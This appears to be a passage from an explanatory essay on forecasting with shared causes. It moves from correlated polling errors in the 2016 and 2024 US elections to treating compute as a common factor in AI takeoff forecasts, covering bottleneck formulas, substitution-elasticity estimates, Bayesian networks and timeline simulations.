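Much of the doubt about the 2016 US presidential election lay in the chance of a polling error shared across states, which some forecasters recognised but set aside. Daily Kos' *Election 2016 forecast* (2016) went through the states Trump still needed and gave Clinton an 88% chance in Florida, 75% in North Carolina and 99% in several others. It concluded that she would win unless the whole polling industry had made an error as large as the one in 1948, when polls wrongly favoured Thomas Dewey over Harry Truman.

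Wang's forecast makes the effect easy to calculate, because he represented the shared error by a single number. His final estimate was that the polls would have to overstate Clinton's position by 2.2 points in every state to turn her win into a tie. He then assumed a typical size for the shared error and used a bell-shaped curve with thick tails (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom) to find the probability of a larger miss. With the lead fixed at 2.2 points, that curve gives:

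| Typical shared error | Clinton's probability of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 1.1 points | 93% |
| 2.5 points | 78% |
| 4.0 points | 69% |

*Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) gives the 93% as the result of a revised assumption. A later post on the Princeton Election Consortium site put Wang's originally assumed error at less than one point and FiveThirtyEight's at about four, though their leads for Clinton were very similar. On this curve, that difference is enough to lower a 99% forecast to one close to FiveThirtyEight's 71%.

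In *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability*, Wang (2016) gave two reasons for choosing a small number. He argued that movements in the combined state polls over the campaign revealed the size of the shared error, and that the final error had averaged 0.6 points over the previous six elections. But if every poll leans the same way throughout a campaign, the lean doesn't show up as movement, and six elections are very few for judging how large a miss could be. The day after the vote, in *Looking ahead*, Wang (2016) wrote that he had misjudged the shared error "by a factor of five", and that this explained why his forecast was the most extreme.

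The three states that decided the election follow the same pattern as A, B and C. The statistician Arnold Barnett analysed them in *Epic Fail?*, published in Chance. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump 21.1% in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, and multiplying these gives a 1 in 125 chance that he would win all three. But Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had chosen the same candidate in 10 of 12 earlier elections. If their chance of disagreeing was 2 in 12, Trump's chance of winning both was (0.230 + 0.165 − 2/12) ÷ 2 = 0.114, three times the 0.038 obtained by assuming independence. Michigan had joined the other two whenever they agreed. From several calculations of this kind, Barnett estimated that Trump had about a 1 in 9 chance of winning all three states and about a 1 in 3 chance of winning at least one.

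Treating the three states as independent would have given Trump a 49% chance of winning at least one. He won 260 electoral votes elsewhere and needed only one of the three, so assuming independence would have exaggerated his chances at this last step. The assumption overstates the favourite's chances when the underdog needs several unlikely results, and the underdog's chances when just one of them is enough.

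Shared errors don't account for all the differences between the forecasts. FiveThirtyEight called them the most important reason it gave Trump a better chance, but it also allowed for the unusually large number of undecided and third-party voters, about 12% compared with 3% in 2012. Linzer attributes the difference to FiveThirtyEight trusting the polls less in general. Barnett found that simple averages of state polls from Real Clear Politics showed a closer race, so they implied a 29% chance for Trump even with the states treated as independent.

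Trump's victory is much stronger evidence against the 1% forecast than against the 29% forecast, since the result was 29 times as probable under the second, but it doesn't prove that 29% was correct. The polls were wrong in many states, but the errors had common causes, so they amount to only a few independent observations. Kennedy and colleagues found that the direction of the polls' error in any given election is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

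In *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) used polls and betting prices to estimate how closely the states would move together in the 2024 US presidential election. They then removed the correlations while keeping each state's odds the same. Two weeks before the vote, their model gave Trump an 84.2% chance of winning with the correlations and 96.8% without them, which left Kamala Harris with 15.8% and 3.2%. Harris had about the same chance, 11–12%, in Pennsylvania and North Carolina, but winning Pennsylvania would have made Michigan and Wisconsin almost certain for her, while winning North Carolina would only have made them likely. Chernov and colleagues warn that correlations are particularly hard to estimate, and that errors in them contributed to the failure of mortgage-default models in the 2008 financial crisis.

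## Compute as a shared cause of takeoff outcomes

The probabilities in a takeoff tree depend on how strongly the supply of compute affects each branch, just as Wang's forecast depended on the size of the shared polling error. The example with A, B and C used invented numbers for these effects. Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have tried to measure part of the real effect, namely how much faster AI research could go if AI supplied unlimited researchers but the number of chips stayed the same.

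### Where compute enters the tree

AI companies use compute to train models, run experiments, and serve finished models to customers and their own researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs. A company short of compute has to take chips from one use to supply another, so a shortage can affect several forks.

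| Question at the fork | What the compute is for | Likely effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| When does AI automate AI research? | Training capable models and running many copies of them | Later |
| How fast is progress after that? | Testing new ideas | Slower |
| How many developers keep up? | Each developer's own training and experiments | Depends on who loses chips |
| How widely do people use AI? | Running models for customers | Less use or higher prices |
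| What can governments restrict? | Chips and data centres, which inspectors can count | More |

A chip shortage can slow the leading developer and still widen its lead. Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips and a rival has 40,000. The leader has signed long contracts, so in a shortage it loses 20,000 chips while the rival loses 24,000. The leader now has fewer chips, but it has five times as many as the rival instead of two and a half times. If an electricity shortage affected only the largest data centres, the lead would shrink.

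Even a shortage that affects everyone equally can change whether event C occurs, because C depends on the gap in months. If every developer slows to half speed, a rival that would have needed four months to match the leader's model needs eight, which is enough to turn C from true to false. A forecaster therefore has to consider both how much compute there is and who would be short of it.

Revenue can strengthen the leader's position further. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that coding agents earn a lot of money and also speed up AI research. The company with the best agent can use the income to buy chips that its rivals also want, although it must use some of them to serve customers.

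Compute is useful to governments because it is physical, but a fixed limit on it weakens as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a cap on the size of training runs would, after two years, permit a model that would have needed nine times as much compute when the cap began. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity says that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so rules to pace AI need a better measure than compute alone. Faster algorithms (event B) should therefore lower the probability that chip controls work.

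### A formula for the bottleneck

A compute bottleneck is a limit on AI progress that more or better researchers, human or AI, can't fully overcome. Economists usually represent such limits with this formula:

```
Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y = pace of progress in AI software      K = compute
L = research labour, human or AI         a = weight on compute
```

Compute (K), labour (L) and pace (Y) are all set to 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) × K. With K = 1 and a = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5⁻⁵ = 32 times today's pace if ρ = −0.2, and twice today's pace if ρ = −1. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb–Douglas form, which has no ceiling.

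| Research labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Many economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead of ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A ρ of −1 gives a σ of 0.5, −0.2 gives 0.83 and 0 gives 1. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants the same output at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can add to output. They are substitutes when σ is above 1, and enough labour can then make up for a lack of compute.

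The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight a, which discussions of the bottleneck usually fix at 0.5. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 6 times today's pace if a = 0.7 and about 410 times if a = 0.3.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They collected yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes:

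```
ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant
```

This gave σ = 2.58, well above 1. On that estimate, compute would not stop an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster. An explosion would only require the growing AI workforce to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that what matters is how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest model, since experiments may have to grow with models to be informative. They represented this by dividing research compute by training compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve,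 in which case even a fixed number of human researchers could start one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. A different constant ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The −0.10 estimate is especially fragile because once the regression accounts for training compute, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate therefore mostly reflects that labs didn't cut staff as wages rose relative to the price of compute, and fast-growing companies might not cut staff anyway.

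The estimate of 2.58 is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moved the estimate from above 1 to below it. With a = 0.5, an estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. Forecasters should give each assumption a probability and estimate the speed of takeoff under each, rather than average 2.58 and −0.10 to get 1.24, a value that neither version of the model supports.

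### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

The debate began when researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, cited an estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, or ρ = −0.4. They argued that if AI research were similar, a takeoff driven only by software would fizzle out before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a takeoff might multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher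 at a lab were as good as its best one.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

Davidson's argument about experiments is more specific to AI. Researchers need compute mainly to test ideas, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests at a given level of ability. One objection is that tests must keep pace with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes this, so better algorithms make training and experiments equally more efficient and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number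 of near-frontier experiments has fallen for ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving.

This is a good point against a very tight bottleneck, but it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in compute. They cite an estimate that algorithms for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If that is right, some of the improvement appears only when labs build bigger models.

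One of the two other arguments to which Davidson gives most weight is that the economists' values of ρ imply implausibly low ceilings. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold, so he expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0. He bases this estimate on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as stopping bad experiments early, rather than on measurement.

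The other is that AI can improve by several routes, including small experiments, better software around existing models, and data that models generate for themselves. Limited compute prevents an explosion only if it blocks all of them. This argument works when the routes are alternatives, but some parts of a system must all improve together. If a model spends half its compute on each of two necessary processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the compute needed for the same work falls from 1 to 0.505, so the model is only about twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI can also improve the other process.

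Davidson puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines it as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in under a year, with no additional hardware. This definition excludes fast takeoffs in which companies keep adding chips, so a forecaster can't use his estimate as the probability of a fast takeoff in general.

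He also thinks that the difference between −0.2 and 0 hardly matters until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Judging by the table, it matters sooner. With 1,000 times today's labour, progress is 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0, a gap that could easily decide whether takeoff lasts less than a year.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula by asking how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Progress would accelerate by itself if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is 9%, though rising, so such an acceleration remains possible in the near future under their model.

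### What the evidence of late 2026 should change

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI uses experimental compute. Each model worked on eight open-ended research problems, with up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip per problem. The model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt at each problem as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

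This matters for the bottleneck because choosing better experiments works like adding chips, in that it multiplies K in the formula and so raises the ceiling. If a whole lab became 2.3 times as efficient, a ceiling of 32 would rise to about 74. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. AI is reaching good solutions sooner, but the rate at which it improves on them isn't increasing. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. Hiding the scoring method on four problems cut efficiency by roughly half, though four problems are too few to be sure. Frontier research also involves many chips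 at once and problems that nobody has set in advance.

The study should raise the probability of fast progress after automation, most of all in futures where compute is scarce, which weakens compute as a shared cause. In the earlier example, the error in treating A and B as independent falls from 0.06 to 0.048 when the probability of B given scarce compute rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that if their trend continued and applied to frontier research, the AI Futures Model's probability that better research judgment alone makes progress accelerate would rise from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the same trend could make progress self-sustaining if AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to humans, but not if humans still received a third of the spending and experiments took more than about 30%.

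According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in a November report on Anthropic that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

If AI alone sped up progress about 1.8 times, the formula with equal weights implies that it made research labour 3.2 times as great if ρ is 0, 3.5 times if ρ is −0.2, and 9 times if ρ is −1. METR (2026) estimated in July that if coding took half of a researcher's time and code output rose eightfold, total output would rise by 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. That estimate fits a weak bottleneck better than a very tight one, but it can't distinguish −0.2 from 0, because those two values give almost the same answer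 at the speed-ups seen so far.

METR's findings should raise the probabilities of A and B by an early date. They are weaker evidence about the late stages of takeoff, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

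OpenAI's figures are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, adds that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch index since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% faster, which supports raising the probability of A, but raising that of B by less than Anthropic's results would suggest.

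OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. If losing 40% of the staff exactly cancels the benefit of the agents, the agents multiply each remaining person's labour by 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. A team with 1.67 times the labour and 70% of the compute should then achieve as much as it did with all its compute and no agents. With equal weights, this requires ρ to be about −0.84, a tight bottleneck with a ceiling of 2.3. But if the weight on compute is 0.59 instead of 0.5, the same answers fit ρ = 0, which implies no ceiling. Survey answers like these can't determine ρ without a good estimate of the weight.

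OpenAI expects in its September report that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's summary in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A tree should therefore give compute more influence at forks late in the takeoff than at the fork for A.

Google DeepMind gave compute more of the credit when explaining its above-trend gains in October 2026. If that explanation is right, a forecaster should raise the probability of rapid progress given ample compute and lower it given scarce compute, which makes the branches more dependent on one another. Both companies could be right about themselves, since one lab may be short of chips while another is short of researchers. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google also show AI doing much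 worse on real research than benchmarks imply. That is a reason to make all the upward changes smaller.

The number of developers that keep up is a separate question. Epoch AI's November work on the compute gap between the United States and China should lower the probability that a Chinese developer leads a takeoff that depends on large experiments, but it matters less for whether Chinese developers can follow closely. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, it put the model only three to six months behind the leaders. Matching a known result may take less compute than finding it. Followers could lose this advantage if AI-run experiments become the main source of progress and the leaders keep their methods secret, so C should be less likely after automation than it is today.

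Deployment depends on efficiency as well as the number of chips. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI reported that one of its models had helped cut the cost of serving users by 20%. The same budget can then serve 25% more users. Such savings should raise the probability of wide use even if compute is scarce, and they also free chips for research.

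### Telling compute apart from other causes

Causes other than compute could also affect several branches. A shortage of good training data, a loss of Taiwan's chip factories, a fall in investment or new regulation could each slow AI research, change who leads and limit deployment. Forecasters who confuse these causes will expect the wrong branches to be correlated.

Some of these causes act only partly through compute. A war that shut down Taiwan's factories would reduce the supply of chips, but it would probably also change military spending and what governments were willing to restrict, so it needs its own link to A, B and C. If it mattered only through the chip supply, those branches would be independent of it once that supply was known. Investment pays for researchers and data as well as chips. It also depends on earlier results, because companies can spend the money they earn from better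 AI on more compute.

Data is a more direct rival, since a lab could have plenty of chips and nothing new to train on. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who expect a lack of high-quality data to hold back AI, and others who think most algorithmic progress has made better use of data and will prevent this. The causes should leave different traces:

| Main limit | Price of renting chips | Who slows down |
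|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips | Rises | Developers with the fewest chips |
| Data | Steady or falling, since extra chips achieve less | Everyone, including developers with ample chips |
| Investment | Falls | Developers that rely on outside money |
| Regulation | Depends on the rule | Developers the rule covers, from the date it applies |

These are tendencies, and the traces overlap when several things change together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that models that reason step by step have improved two to three times as fast as others on some measures. But within a few months developers also began to use more compute for running models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Causes are also hard to separate at OpenAI, where the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, just as researchers were using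 more agents and had more compute. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that can't be repeated.

A lab could separate some of these causes by randomly giving some teams more chips, others more agents, and others both, then comparing the results. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ. The changes would have to be large, because ordinary variation between teams would hide the effect of small ones. If a team's research labour doubles and its compute stays the same, the formula with equal weights predicts 1.33 times the progress for ρ = −1 and 1.41 times for ρ = 0. With ten times the labour, the predictions are 1.8 and 3.2 times.

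## Building the shared cause into the tree

A forecaster can put compute into the tree now and revise the probabilities later, because waiting for randomised trials of chips and agents isn't practical. She could make compute the first fork, draw a network of causes, or run a simulation whose formulas share inputs. If she has only separate forecasts, she can join them with a function called a copula or report only bounds on the joint probabilities.

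### Compute as the first fork

The simplest option is to put "Will compute be ample or scarce?" at the root and build the tree for A, B and C under each answer. The earlier calculation used this method to get 0.204 for all three events. Readers can check the calculation by hand, and each specialist only has to imagine two clearly described worlds. "Ample" needs a verifiable definition, such as the leading lab having at least three times its 2026 compute by a set date.

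The earlier calculation assumed that A and B don't affect each other once compute is known. But AI that can replace the best researchers (A) would probably help improve a lab's algorithms (B), so the forecaster now gives B four probabilities.

| Probability of B | If A happens | If A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ample compute | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Scarce compute | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The other numbers stay the same. Compute is ample with probability 0.6. If compute is ample, A has a probability of 0.8 and C has a probability of 0.7. If it is scarce, those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2.

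```
P(all three) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.70 × 0.7  +  0.4 × 0.3 × 0.24 × 0.2
             = 0.2352 + 0.0058 = 0.241

P(none)      = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.3  +  0.4 × 0.7 × 0.96 × 0.8
             = 0.0288 + 0.2150 = 0.244
```

The marginals are still 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, but P(B|A) has risen from 0.50 to 0.61. The forecaster has to decide whether she believes the higher number. Her original 0.50 was supposed to cover every reason for A and B to happen together. If she still thinks 0.50 is right, she has to weaken the effect of compute until it and the effect of A together give that number.

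The drawback of this option is that each yes-or-no cause doubles the size of the tree, so including compute, investment and a war over Taiwan would require eight copies of the original tree.

### Drawing a network

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which factors directly affect which others. Each factor has a table of probabilities that depend only on the factors with arrows pointing to it.

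```
            Compute
           /   |   \
          v    v    v
          A -> B    C
```

This network needs nine probabilities: one for compute, two for A, four for B and two for C. A full tree of four yes-or-no questions needs 15. The gap grows quickly with more events, and for ten events that depend only on compute, the network needs 21 probabilities while the full tree needs 2,047.

Each missing arrow reduces the number of probabilities needed by adding an assumption. Leaving out the arrow between B and C means assuming that learning B has happened wouldn't change the probability of C for someone who already knows about compute and A. That would be wrong if labs published their new algorithms, because the developers of downloadable models could then copy them. An interviewer can test the assumption by telling a specialist in C that compute is ample, then asking whether learning that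 B has happened would change her probability for C.

If the arrows stand for causes, we can also use the network to predict the effect of a policy. Suppose a government blocks A. This doesn't change the supply of compute, so the probability of B becomes 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.136. If A fails to happen without being blocked, the probability of B is lower, at 0.088, because the failure is also evidence that compute is scarce. Without the arrow from A to B, blocking A would leave the probability of B at 0.40. A government considering a ban on automated AI research should therefore find out whether that arrow exists before focusing on the exact probabilities.

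An early network of this kind for AI came from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which published its work in 2021 and 2022. The project expanded Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of disagreements about AI safety into a software model linking hypotheses about, for example, how AI might advance and whether safety research would succeed. The software could hold probabilities, but the project mainly tried to map which disagreements bear on which others. Someone building a takeoff tree can still use such a map to look for missing arrows.

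### Revising the tree after news

Suppose a chip maker opens a large factory a year early. The forecaster thinks this had a probability of 0.8 if compute will be ample and 0.3 if it will be scarce. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ample compute rises from 0.6 to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8. She replaces 0.6 with 0.8 in the tree and recalculates the probabilities that depend on it.

| | Before the news | After the news |
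|---|---|---|
| Ample compute | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.241 | 0.316 |
| Exactly two | 0.262 | 0.313 |
| Exactly one | 0.253 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.244 | 0.146 |

The government's defences cost $2 billion and save $10 billion if all three events happen. Their average gain is now about $1.2 billion instead of $0.4 billion.

A forecaster who left compute out of her tree might treat the factory as evidence about A alone. She would raise A to 0.7, keep her conditional probabilities for B and C, and get a probability of 0.281 for all three together. This is too low because the factory also makes B and C more likely in ways that don't depend on A.

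Changing one number is enough only if the news affects the scenarios solely through compute. If the factory had promised all its chips to the leading lab, downloadable models might fall further behind, and the forecaster would also have to lower the probability of C given ample compute.

She can then find out which inputs matter most by raising each by 0.1 and leaving the others alone. These are the effects on the probabilities from before the news:

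| Input raised by 0.1 | Change in "all three" | Change in "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Ample compute | +0.038 | −0.049 |
| A, if compute is ample | +0.029 | −0.014 |
| A, if compute is scarce | +0.002 | −0.031 |
| B, if compute is ample and A happens | +0.034 | 0 |
| B, if compute is ample and A does not happen | 0 | −0.004 |
| B, if compute is scarce and A happens | +0.002 | 0 |
| B, if compute is scarce and A does not happen | 0 | −0.022 |
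| C, if compute is ample | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| C, if compute is scarce | +0.003 | −0.027 |

Compute has the largest effect in both columns, though its lead is small for "all three". The estimates for scarce compute hardly affect "all three" but strongly affect "none". A team worried about a fast takeoff and a team worried about a stall should therefore interview different experts.

Changing every input by 0.1 can mislead if the forecaster is much less sure of some inputs than of others. Suppose she thinks the probability of ample compute could reasonably be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and that of C given ample compute from 0.6 to 0.8. The range for compute moves the probability of "all three" from 0.165 to 0.316, while the range for C moves it only from 0.207 to 0.275. The defences are worthwhile if that probability is above 0.2, which requires a probability of ample compute above 0.49, so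 only her doubt about compute could change the decision.

### Feedback between AI and chips

AI could also improve the supply of compute, by designing better chips or helping to run the factories. Representing this in the network would require an arrow from A back to compute. But the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, because each factor's probability would then depend on itself.

The solution is to split time into periods and give each factor a separate copy in each one. Compute in the first period affects A in the first period, and both affect compute in the second. Suppose the forecaster gives these probabilities for ample compute in the second period:

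| First period | A happened | A did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ample compute | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Scarce compute | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The probability of ample compute in the second period is then 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80) + 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.30) = 0.696. If A had no effect on chips, so that the right-hand column applied in every case, the probability would be 0.60. The feedback also makes the later branches depend more on A. If A happened in the first period, the probability of ample compute in the second is 0.86 with the feedback and 0.70 without it.

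The periods should be shorter than the time a change takes to get around the loop. A chip factory takes years to build, so two-year periods may be short enough for hardware. But better algorithms can speed up AI research within weeks, and a tree with two-year periods would miss most of that. Forecasters who need many short periods usually write a simulation instead of a tree.

### Simulations with shared parameters

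A simulation replaces the yes-or-no questions with quantities, such as the growth of compute or the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. The computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity, calculates a whole future from those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability of a branch is the share of runs that end in it.

Each run has to use the same draw wherever a quantity appears. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, AI takes four years to automate coding and another two to reach superintelligence. If it is fast, the two stages take two years and one year. Superintelligence then arrives within three years with a probability of 0.5. But if two teams each forecast one stage and someone combines their forecasts as if they were independent, that probability falls to 0.25. The combined forecast also includes futures in which superintelligence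 takes four or five years, which can't happen at either speed.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a simulation of this kind that Tom Davidson built in 2023. In it, AI improves continuously with more training compute and better algorithms, and increasingly helps with its own development. Epoch AI put the model online in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, with results from 10,000 sets of sampled parameters and an analysis of which parameters mattered most. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding AI's help with its own development moved the median date for human-level AI to 2043, from 2053 in an earlier model by Ajeya Cotra.

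Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that with the newer data, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The original dates look far too late, but compute was an explicit input, so people could correct it and see the effect on every result.

*GATE* (2025), a later model that Epoch AI hosts, adds the economy. In it, research on hardware and software makes computing more efficient, which affects how much computing power accumulates. The model also includes the cost of expanding production quickly, so more investment doesn't produce chips immediately.

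More detail doesn't always make a model better. Thomas Kwa wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) partly because the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, and one of them could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, which is hard to measure. Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't use task length. Its median date for AI automating more than 99% of AI research and development is 2032.

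Kwa's model includes compute as a shared cause but leaves out most of the uncertainty about it. In every run, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly along a fixed path, so the spread of the results can't show what a chip shortage would do. Anyone using the model for a takeoff tree should run it with several paths for compute and give each path a probability.

The model also draws nearly all its parameters independently, so sharing them within a run doesn't capture a cause they have in common. Kwa finds that the date moves beyond 2036 only if software improvements become much harder to find and each gain in capability automates little extra work. If each had a probability of 0.1 and they were independent, the probability of both would be 0.01. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055. They could plausibly be correlated, since both would follow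 if the remaining research problems were much harder than the ones AI has solved.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, first published in December 2025, forecasts when AI will automate coding and how fast takeoff will be after that. Each run uses one set of parameters throughout. For example, if a run draws a high value for how quickly ideas become harder to find, progress is slower both before and after AI automates coding.

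After AI automates coding, the result depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. With Eli Lifland's parameters, better taste alone makes progress accelerate in 38% of runs. In the median run, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved. Keeping up the pace would then require more compute, so chip supply matters most in the runs where better taste is not enough.

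Early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur together in the model. In 17% of all runs, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the project's older model for AI 2027. Among runs where AI becomes superhuman at coding in 2027, the share is 35%. The two occur together partly because some parameters strengthen the effects of automation at every stage. The project also deliberately correlated the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste.

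Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, isn't sure the link is right. He can imagine the reverse, in which a late start makes takeoff extremely fast because so many chips exist by then. Compute would then be a shared cause with opposite effects on the two outcomes. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, so a careful user would run the model with both assumptions.

#### Adjustments by hand

Both forecasters adjusted the model's results. Lifland moved his median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He also forecast a faster takeoff, raising the chance that AI gets from automated coding to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He did this mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept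 the model's median date but widened the range on both sides, and shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

These are sensible corrections, and publishing the numbers before and after makes them easy to check. But adjusting the dates and the takeoff speeds separately loses the connection between them. Lifland's three-year figure rose by 17 percentage points, and a reader can't tell whether the added probability of a fast takeoff belongs to futures with early or late dates.

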